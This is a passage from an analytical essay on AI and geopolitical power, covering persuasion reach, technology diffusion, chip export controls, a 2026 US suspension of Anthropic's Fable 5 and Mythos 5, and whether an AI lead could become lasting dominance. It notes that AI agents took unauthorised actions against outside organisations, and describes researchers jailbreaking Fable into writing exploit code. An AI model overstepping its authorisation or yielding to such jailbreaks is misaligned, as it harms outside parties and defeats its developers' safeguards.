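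A hypothetical example shows how much reach matters. A foreign campaign reaches 2 per cent of a country's 10 million voters and changes the votes of 5 per cent of those it reaches. It wins 10,000 votes, or 0.1 per cent of the total. Doubling the persuasiveness of the campaign's AI model would raise that share to 0.2 per cent. The campaign could decide a very close election, but it would need a much larger audience to sway the country's elections reliably. An experiment in which an AI changes volunteers' minds measures only the 5 per cent figure, the share of people persuaded once reached, because the volunteers have already agreed to listen.

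False information can also affect machines directly. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report, and American trading algorithms reacted to it. Daniels and Chang see this as an unintended early demonstration of how an information attack could harm an economy. Like cyberattacks, information attacks can cause damage more easily than they can obtain a particular concession.

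### Inventing a technology or spreading it

All four uses depend on having good AI and on putting it to work, but experts disagree about which matters more. The usual explanation of how technology makes a country powerful is that invention lets it dominate a new, fast-growing industry, earn monopoly profits while others catch up, and become the leading economy. On this view, the country with the best AI laboratories and models has the advantage.

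In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2021) attributes the rise of great powers to the spread of general-purpose technologies through the whole economy. He argues that such technologies have a large effect only after many industries have learned to use them. The country that trains enough people to do this gains the most, even if the original breakthrough came from elsewhere.

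Ding tests the two explanations on three industrial revolutions:

- **Britain in the first industrial revolution.** The usual account stresses monopoly profits from cotton textiles. Ding stresses the spread of iron into many kinds of production, which brought a delayed surge in growth. He finds that Britain's institutions were better at producing a large pool of skilled mechanics, who could make and maintain ordinary machinery.
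- **The United States in the second.** Both America and Germany overtook Britain. Theories that focus on new industries point to chemistry and chemical engineers, but Ding gives more weight to interchangeable manufacture, the making of standard parts that fit any copy of a product. This method spread gradually across American industry, with the help of a large supply of average mechanical engineers.
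- **Japan in the third.** Japan outpaced the United States in the growth of leading industries from 1960 to 1990 and dominated the production of key information technologies. But its progress in catching up with American income and productivity stalled in the 1990s, while the gap in the use of computers widened. Ding finds that American institutions did more to broaden the supply of computer engineering skills.

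Japan is the most useful of these cases because the two explanations predict different results. If success in new industries were enough, Japan should have kept gaining on the United States. The British case is harder to judge because cotton and iron both grew, and Britain led in both. Historians also disagree about which industries led each revolution, so the result depends partly on how a researcher classifies them.

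In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a European trade policy think tank, Ding said that his book does not fully explain Britain's rise. He examines how technology gave Britain an economic lead, if technology was the driving force. His theory therefore allows for other causes, such as empire, coal and finance. It also largely leaves out how economic leadership leads to influence over other states.

Advanced AI could weaken the lesson about skills. Mechanics and engineers were scarce in Ding's cases because each took years to train. In Sytsma's Agent World, a firm could run more AI engineers instead of training people. But however many AI engineers it ran, a hospital would still have to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A central difference between the two views is therefore how far AI can manage its own adoption.

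Armed forces face a similar problem. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required less reorganisation than aircraft carriers, which were also expensive and needed new kinds of training, careers and tactics. Horowitz expects forces that experiment often to adapt more easily than old organisations with a narrow idea of their main task.

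Daniels and Chang give examples of resistance to new military methods. The US Air Force preferred bombers with crews to intercontinental missiles until President Eisenhower put direct pressure on it. Earlier, many European states did not copy Napoleon's mass army despite his victories, because it threatened the social hierarchy within their own forces. In both cases the new method was known and the obstacle was inside the organisation. This suggests that a general with a frontier model may do less with it than a rival who has a slightly worse model but is willing to reorganise the staff.

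### The United States and China

If invention determines which country gains the most power from AI, the United States is ahead, according to Segal's figures for notable models and GPU clusters. But the number of models is a limited measure even of invention, because China's best model matters more to its position than its fifteenth.

If the outcome depends on diffusion, the answer is less clear. For *AI and Geopolitics* (2023), a RAND paper, Pavel, Ke and colleagues consulted technologists, policymakers and scholars. The consensus was that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, but might be better at integrating existing AI into its work, weapons and systems. The participants based this on China's record of refining technologies from elsewhere and on the Communist Party's preference for uses across society. Ding later argued nearly the opposite, that China is weaker at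 spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them. They may disagree partly because they mean different things by diffusion. A government can order cameras installed in every city more easily than it can get thousands of small factories to find profitable uses for a language model.

CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, also finds that which country leads depends on how AI is used. It credits the United States with a coherent approach to AI in warfare but places it behind China in using AI for state power, especially for techno-authoritarian control. Daniels and Chang cite a count of more than 80 countries that have adopted Chinese surveillance technology since 2008. That spread would show Chinese influence only if the buyers changed their policies to keep the equipment working or to please the supplier.

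The number of users is a poor measure of how deeply AI has entered an economy. Pruet and colleagues estimate that roughly one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models, a remarkable spread for a product about three years old. But a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and an engineer who works with AI agents all day each count as one user. The American figures from August 2024 showed the same gap between the number of users and the share of working hours.

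Heavy use can also fail to produce economic gains, as it did in the first electric factories. A company may use AI to write reports twice as fast but still wait just as long for a manager to approve them. To compare the United States with China, analysts would need to know which industries use AI, for what share of their work, and how much more they produce as a result. The number of models and users in each country can be misleading on all three.

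### When the ingredients of power change

Comparisons of this kind assume that both countries are competing for the same things. Daniels and Chang think AI may change what power consists of, as well as how much each country has. They compare a major innovation to a change in the natural environment, which can turn a useless trait into a valuable one. The spread of railways, for example, helped countries that already had the materials for steel.

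Daniels and Chang argue that AI adds new ingredients to national power, including compute, data, people who can build AI systems, and organisations that can manage all three safely. AI also changes the importance of old ones. They expect population to count for less and productive scientists to count for more, because AI will help scientists search for new designs, run experiments and read research in many languages.

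They treat the importance of each ingredient as a coefficient, a number by which to multiply it. In this invented example, neither country changes at all:

| | Population | Scientists | Power before AI | Power after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 | 4 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Country B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

Before AI, population has a weight of 0.7 and science a weight of 0.3. After AI, the weights are reversed and Country B overtakes Country A. The table only shows how a ranking can change while each country's resources stay the same. Daniels and Chang would not accept it as a real measurement, since they argue that power depends on the particular contest and that attempts to find a universal measure have failed.

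AI may also change what states seek. Before the Industrial Revolution, productivity grew slowly, so conquest was one of the main ways for states to become richer. Later, they could grow through technology and trade, which made territory less attractive. Daniels and Chang worry that AI could shift incentives again by making mass surveillance and propaganda more attractive. In East Germany, more than 1.5 per cent of the population worked for the secret police as employees or informers. Automated surveillance could watch more people with far fewer staff, so governments that once found such control too expensive might try it.

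Daniels and Chang present these changes as early thinking, and some are better supported than others. Access to compute clearly matters, because building AI already requires it, but Pruet and colleagues still consider it an open question whether computing capability will become a decisive resource for national power. The prediction about scientists depends on what kind of AI arrives. It fits Tool World, where AI makes each scientist more productive. In Agent World, AI systems can do the research themselves, so a country with few scientists and a lot of compute might overtake one with famous universities.

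### A test on two invented states

Suppose one country, Arvia, has the world's best AI model but uses it for only 5 per cent of its work, while another, Belmar, has a weaker model and uses it for 50 per cent. Arvia's model saves 30 per cent of the time on each task it is used for, and Belmar's saves 15 per cent. Across the whole economy, Arvia saves 1.5 per cent of working time and Belmar saves 7.5 per cent. If nothing else changed, Arvia would have to use its model for a quarter of all work to catch up.

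Belmar therefore has the better economic position, as Ding would expect. It has also had practice changing how its ministries and companies work, which should help if a better model becomes available. Its armed forces probably also have an advantage in supply, maintenance and planning, where thousands of small improvements add up.

Arvia may do better in intelligence and cyber operations. A few hundred specialists with the best model could find a flaw that Belmar's specialists miss with theirs, even if nobody else in Arvia uses AI. Arvia could also make a scientific breakthrough that requires the best model, such as a sensor that finds submarines. Belmar's use of a weaker model in every office would not help if no number of copies could solve the problem. In persuasion, Arvia's small team might write better messages, but Belmar could be more persuasive overall if it had a larger audience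 or knew the people it wanted to reach better.

Having the best model matters most where one success is enough, while wide adoption matters most where gains come from millions of ordinary tasks. Arvia's and Belmar's advantages give them influence only when they affect a third country's choices. Belmar has more to offer a country that wants cheap goods and loans, but Arvia may have more influence over one that fears Arvia will read its ministers' messages, at least until that country improves its security.

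Belmar's position also depends on who runs its model. If the model runs in Arvia's data centres, Arvia could threaten to cut off Belmar's access. A state that had built AI into half of its work would have far more to lose than one that relied on it less.

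## What it means to control advanced AI

If Belmar runs its models in Arvia's data centres, it can use AI but does not control it. Owning the equipment does not guarantee control either. In November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 AI chips sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Five months earlier, a US government order had cut off users worldwide from Anthropic's own model, Fable 5.

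Controlling advanced AI means deciding who can use the chips or a model's parameters and for what, whereas possession means having the chips or a copy of the parameters. Control over inputs is the ability to supply or withhold what developers need to build and run AI, such as chip designs, manufacturing machines, memory and electricity. Control over access is the ability to decide who may use a finished model or a cloud service. A holder has control over a system's behaviour if the system does what the holder wants.

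Input controls, such as limits on chip exports, work slowly. Chips already sold keep working after exports stop, so the full effect may take years. A company can close a customer's account in minutes, but a customer with a good alternative may be working again the same day.

### Chokepoints and surveillance

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how states use economic networks as instruments of power. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut rivals off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The state can also monitor what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could see every cell.

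Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, after American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions, and Iran found it much harder to collect payment for its oil. Either effect requires a hub, laws that let the state give orders to the hub's owner, and officials who can use those laws.

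A company that serves a model from its own data centres can store what its customers send to it. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). If a foreign ministry used the model to draft its negotiating position, the draft could remain on an American company's servers for a month. The US government could read it if it could legally compel the company to hand it over.

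### Which assets are strategic

Few products give a state this kind of hold over others, and governments often misjudge which ones do. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a rough formula for identifying the ones that need attention from the top of government:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the part of its costs and benefits that companies or individual armed services ignore when they act alone. Nationalisation here means how far those costs and benefits set one country against another, not state ownership. Because the formula multiplies the three, a very low score on any of them makes the overall score low. Nuclear weapons are enormously important but may score low on externality, since governments already manage them closely. Basic medical research scores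 low on nationalisation because rivals can easily share its benefits.

An asset can have large externalities for several reasons. Some industries are hard to enter because experience and scale keep adding to the leader's advantage. Chinese defence firms, for example, still trailed the best makers of aircraft engines despite government support. Other assets, such as railways, bring the wider economy benefits that their builders cannot charge for. Others have few suppliers and few substitutes, so buyers are vulnerable if supply is cut off. In the First World War, the British blockade stopped Germany from importing Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives.

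Advanced AI plausibly fits all three descriptions, but control over inputs comes mainly from a shortage of suppliers. Ding and Dafoe show how easily officials overlook the number of suppliers. In 1986, the United States treated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and elsewhere. Many of those tools were standard models with suppliers in several countries, and the limits held back new producers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing American dependence on Japan. Two years later, the clothing company Avtex announced that it was closing, and military planners discovered that it was the only producer of a rayon fibre they needed for missiles and rockets.

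### The chip supply chain

The main chokepoints in AI are in chip production, which is why several proposals for enforcing international limits on AI start there.

| Stage | Main suppliers | What a refusal would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia, AMD) | Sales of the leading AI chips |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | New production lines for the most advanced chips |
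| Fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC), then South Korea (Samsung) | Output of most leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) | Assembly of finished AI chips |
| Critical minerals | China | Parts and materials at many of the other stages |
| Electricity | Any country that can build power stations and lines | Growth of data centres in that country |

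No country controls every stage of the AI supply chain. Nvidia designs the H200 chip in the United States, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, using machines from the Netherlands. Each supplier also depends on the others, so a state that refuses to supply them can hurt itself. Electricity is different because many countries can generate it. A power shortage can delay a data centre for years, but foreign suppliers usually cannot cause that shortage.

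China's strongest counter-leverage is in minerals. It refines roughly nine tenths of the world's rare earths, which go into powerful magnets, and produces nearly all of its gallium, which goes into some specialised semiconductors. In October 2025, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the rule for a year after President Trump met President Xi at the end of that month. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The threat of mineral restrictions may have contributed to that decision, but Nvidia had also lobbied for the sales for months.

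### Export controls and the H200

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia designed slower versions that fell just below the limits, and the government widened the rules in 2023 to cover them. The Biden administration later wrote a much broader rule that capped chip exports country by country and would also have covered model parameters. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

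The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, two generations behind its leading Rubin chips. Until January 2026, American officials refused licences to sell it to China by default. They then began to judge applications case by case, under conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers bought for domestic use, independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff when the chips passed through the country on their way to China.

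Permission led to few sales at first. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible in July, although more Chinese buyers had licences. Washington eventually approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet firms obtained about 10,000 chips each. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, which include chips other than the H200. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

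Both governments were applying pressure. Beijing was restricting imports because it wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, in The Straits Times, reports that on 16 November Washington had also moved to limit chip sales to any foreign data centre that planned to give Chinese companies remote access. With remote access, a company in Shanghai can train a model on rented chips in another country without possessing any.

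Such rules cost the seller little while chips are scarce. The bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data centre revenue in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting. But Kress expected no effect on total revenue because so many other customers were waiting for advanced chips. If supply caught up with demand, Nvidia would lose a sale with each refusal and have more reason to lobby against the rules.

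The H200 case shows that American control over supply is real but gives less influence than one would expect from the number of chips. Washington could refuse China the chips but could not make Beijing accept them on American terms. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the November rule by promising unspecified countermeasures.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use, while a small group of trusted partners received Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

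At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

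The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic, but not US permanent residents. Anthropic could not reliably check people's nationality while they were using the models, so it disabled both for everyone, including Americans. Businesses whose software called Fable automatically could also lose the service. Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

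Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He relied on two legal provisions:

- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

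Neither provision fits the order easily. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the first provision concerns certain countries, while the order covered nearly all foreigners. More fundamentally, a user who sends Fable a question and reads the reply never receives the model. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export to that person's country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. The Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

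The government's best reply is that users could copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers. The essay compares this with software, where a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from the version a computer runs. The regulations still do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of copying Fable should not make every conversation with it an export. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and members of Congress had already asked Commerce to state its legal authority.

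In remarks reported by S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, defended the order as the result of the government's own assessment of the model's risks. He also explained that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This lets the government act quickly, but it also means fewer people have to agree before it does.

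### How allies reacted and how the order ended

American allies lost access along with everyone else. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Days before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with the EU's cybersecurity agency, but EU officials now had to take the matter to the White House. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said Europe was "not a security risk" and called for it to reduce its dependence on foreign technology faster.

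At the G7 summit in France that week, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi asked for broad access to American models. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that President Macron warned that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. His threat will mean little unless French buyers can find a good enough alternative. Still, it shows a drawback of using a chokepoint, since customers who have seen one cutoff have more reason to prepare for the next.

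On 26 June, the government allowed a list of American organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos again. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's own changes and promises. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It offered designated officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and promised to report significant safeguard failures quickly. It also committed staff and compute to joint research. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

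### The company and the government

Anthropic could disable its models, but the government could make it do so. The company objected publicly but complied the same evening. It chose to comply by disabling the models for everyone, including Americans whom the order did not cover. The government might have faced less resistance at home if Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality.

The government's control was mainly the power to prohibit. It could stop Anthropic from serving foreigners, but it could not as easily make the company serve someone against its wishes. In its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, then sued over the supply chain designation and won at least one early ruling.

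Anthropic has also denied access without a government order. In September 2025, it stopped serving companies more than half owned by entities in China and other countries it considered adversarial, wherever those companies operated. An executive estimated the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Either the company or the US government can therefore cut off a foreign customer's access to an American model.

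The events of June 2026 are strong evidence that the United States can deny access to a model, but weaker evidence that denial gives it power over other states. Lutnick's order made no demands of Britain or the EU. To coerce a foreign government, the United States would have had to tell it what to do to get the model back. Whether that worked would have depended on how much the government needed Fable, and users could still turn to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model.

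### Whether the system obeys

Control over inputs and access is of little use if the system does not follow orders. An intelligence agency gains nothing from an AI agent that searches the wrong network or invents its findings. A government that threatens an AI-run cyberattack also needs to be sure it can halt the attack. Otherwise, its opponent has less reason to give in, because giving in may not prevent the damage. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations.

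Control also depends on whose instructions the model follows. Anthropic wants Fable to refuse dangerous requests, but an attacker can try to defeat its safeguards with a technique known as a jailbreak, which moves some control from the developer to the user. Anthropic tries to prevent this with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. It sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor mistake is less likely to let a dangerous one through. The filter it added in June also blocked harmless programming work more often. A developer can therefore gain some control over a model's behaviour by making the model less useful.

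The government feared that Fable's safeguards might fail, so its order restricted who could use the model at all. Restricting access to a model can substitute for reliable control over its behaviour only if the same ability is unavailable elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, every other model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the demonstration attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the suspension did very little to limit access to the particular ability that had prompted it.

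A government that runs a foreign open-weight model on its own machines can retrain it, remove its refusals and use it without a foreign company monitoring how it is used. But the government may still not know what the developer trained the model to do, and examining the parameters does not reveal whether the model will behave differently in some rare situation.

### How control weakens

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall them. The value of controlling access to closed models therefore depends partly on how far open models lag behind them. In 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open models had matched the scores of the best closed ones 5 to 22 months later, depending on the test. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many tests. Because the methods differ, these figures alone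 do not show that the gap had shrunk. Both also predate the models of late 2026.

Even a short delay can matter when progress is fast. At the pace METR measured, a model three months behind the leader could handle tasks only a little over half as long as the leader could. Such a model may be good enough to translate tax forms, but not to find a software flaw before an opponent does.

A rival can also shorten the delay through distillation, which means training its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this with its models. Restricting access makes distillation harder, since each account can collect only so many answers before the company notices. But a service with hundreds of millions of users has to distinguish accounts used for distillation from those of ordinary heavy users.

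A rival who stole the parameters would have the whole model at once, and the owner could not cut off access by closing an account. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, so input controls can limit the damage when access control fails. They cannot help much if the thief needs only a few copies.

Smuggling weakens the input controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know about the trade. Renting chips abroad also weakens the controls and may be legal, a gap that Washington tried to close in November.

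Substitution takes longer but can end a dependency permanently. Germany survived the nitrate blockade because its chemists had learned to make nitrogen compounds from air, and its industry expanded production during the war. China's restrictions on the H200 similarly make its companies use domestic processors. Beijing accepts worse or scarcer chips now to give Chinese manufacturers customers and experience. An embargo also helps them gain both, as Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang argued when he lobbied for sales. The speed of substitution is disputed, and it affects how long any country's lead can last.

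### A machine maker, a host and a customer

The Netherlands has no leading frontier model, but the Dutch company ASML has no rival in making the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it ship those machines to China. This gives the Netherlands substantial control over inputs to AI, though it shares that control with the United States. The machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a legal claim over some exports, and American officials pressed the Dutch to restrict sales.

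Dutch leverage is also slow and blunt. If ASML stopped selling new machines, existing factories would continue to make chips as long as they could maintain their equipment. The refusal would hurt TSMC, Samsung and their customers worldwide. It would not restore access to a model that Washington had just switched off, and the Dutch lost access to Fable in June like everyone else. The Dutch politician Geert Wilders joined the calls for AI sovereignty that followed (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

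A Gulf state that hosts foreign data centres is in nearly the opposite position. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to a huge campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies plan to run AI services. The host controls the land, permits and electricity, so it could shut the buildings down. But the chips need American export licences, and the operators must follow American law. An order like Lutnick's would cut off Emirati users even if the model ran a few kilometres from their offices. The November chip rule also limits which customers the host can seek, since a data centre intended to serve Chinese companies may not get its next shipment of chips.

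The host country's influence would grow if a large share of an American company's computing capacity were in its territory, because moving would take the company years. Seizing the site would be a poor use of that influence. The host could run open-weight models on the seized chips, but it could not expect replacements, and other companies would hesitate to build there.

A country that uses AI heavily and supplies none of it has the least control. Many European countries are close to this position. In expert reactions reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable, so he preferred contracts guaranteeing access, tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats.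 Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against relying on companies to keep publishing open-weight models.

A good fallback can reduce the danger at much lower cost than a national frontier model. Belmar saves 7.5 per cent of its working time with AI, and would lose that whole saving if Arvia cut off access and Belmar had no substitute. Suppose Belmar keeps an open-weight model ready on its own machines, and this model saves 12 per cent of the time on each task instead of 15. Belmar would then still save 6 per cent, so a cutoff would lose it 1.5 per cent of its working time, plus the trouble of switching. But Belmar would have to buy enough chips in advance, test the model in its hospitals and tax offices, and pay for equipment that might sit idle for years.

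## Whether a lead in AI can become lasting dominance

A country can use a lead in AI against others only until they catch up or find a substitute. Most technological leads have ended that way. AI might be different, because a country could use good AI to build better AI and could spend what it earns from AI on more chips. The dispute is over whether the leading country would improve its AI this way faster than others could copy it.

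### Three kinds of advantage

A first-mover advantage is a temporary head start. OpenAI had one after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The model topped Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year before a competitor's model overtook it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a far greater advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has what he calls a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it ever does so.

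*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses its title phrase for a kind of competition in which having a lead helps the leader extend it. Gaps in productivity and income widen until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The definition depends on how the gap will change rather than on its current size, so a country only 10 per cent richer than its rival could have a decisive advantage, while one ten times richer might not.

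Suppose a state secretly finds a way to disable every rival's nuclear weapons, and its rivals need two years to find a defence. For those two years the state has a decisive strategic advantage but not a decisive economic advantage, because its economy is no larger than before and nothing is widening its lead.

A state's economy might also permanently outgrow that of a nuclear-armed rival while the rival could still destroy the state's cities. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Russia. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that seeking dominance over a nuclear power would be a huge gamble even with very capable AI. No state can rehearse a first strike or a cyberattack on the real target, so it could hardly be certain of success. Even a strike that destroyed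 95 per cent of 400 warheads would leave 20.

Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would bring military or political dominance. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that a country far enough ahead in technology would probably find a way to remove a rival's ability to strike back, though he concedes this is speculative.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) asks whether a country could reach a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. If two countries both grow by 3 per cent a year, the richer one stays richer by the same proportion. But if AI could do all human work, including physical work, an economy could use its output to make more workers, in the form of chips and robots, and growth would keep accelerating, much as in Sytsma's Agent World. Davidson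 notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Under this equation, a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so bigger economies grow faster. Take k = 0.01, time in years, and two countries that start with outputs of 1 and 0.5:

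| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |

The smaller economy nearly doubles in 90 years, but its share of the two countries' output falls from a third to a twelfth. In year 100 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so the equation can describe only a period before shortages of energy, materials or new ideas slow growth. The argument holds only if that period is long enough, and growth during it fast enough, for output to double every couple of years. Davidson thinks doubling within weeks may be physically possible.

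The equation assumes that countries don't trade with one another, and Davidson accepts that trade changes who wins. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow the United States. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies.

Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during its industrial rise, and a similar multiple would give the United States about 70 per cent. The comparison is weak because Britain went from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, and a country that starts at 1 per cent has much more room to multiply its share. A bloc of allies looks more realistic, but by Davidson's figures the United States, the European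 Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce only about 50.5 per cent, so the bloc would lose its majority if almost any member left.

A second difficulty is that no country can make everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover the Dutch company's know-how before it could produce more of the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. But the leader would keep its share of the total, and rapid growth would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

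His example works because everyone loses the same proportion. If the leader instead started with 60 of the world's 100 units of output and lost two thirds, while the rest of the world lost one third, it would have 20 units against the others' 27, and they would be on course to outgrow it. A country that relies on a few foreign suppliers for its chips could easily lose more than they do.

### Diffusion and the fear of being next

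Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that a lead in AI would last. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on training techniques from American companies. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Buyers can also take apart a chip or a robot to see how it works.

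Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to help this along. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by selling its services abroad. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that make Americans richer.

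A bloc that tried to outgrow everyone else would also set a precedent that could be used against its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson's two main answers are that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away. The second is more convincing, because Britain lost access to Fable in June 2026 and could not get an exemption, even though it shares much of its ideology with the United States.

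Davidson concludes that the leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a strong, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. The most likely version is a US-led alliance that extends its controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in a coup might also make the effort, but Davidson does not know whether anyone will.

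Even then, a lead based only on better technology might end once technology stopped improving and followers caught up. Davidson suggests that a leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's available energy could keep that share after others had matched its technology.

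Davidson also considers whether a single company could do this. If it had $1 trillion of machines that doubled in number every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the world. He considers this unlikely, though he later raised his estimate of how fast such machines might multiply.

### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

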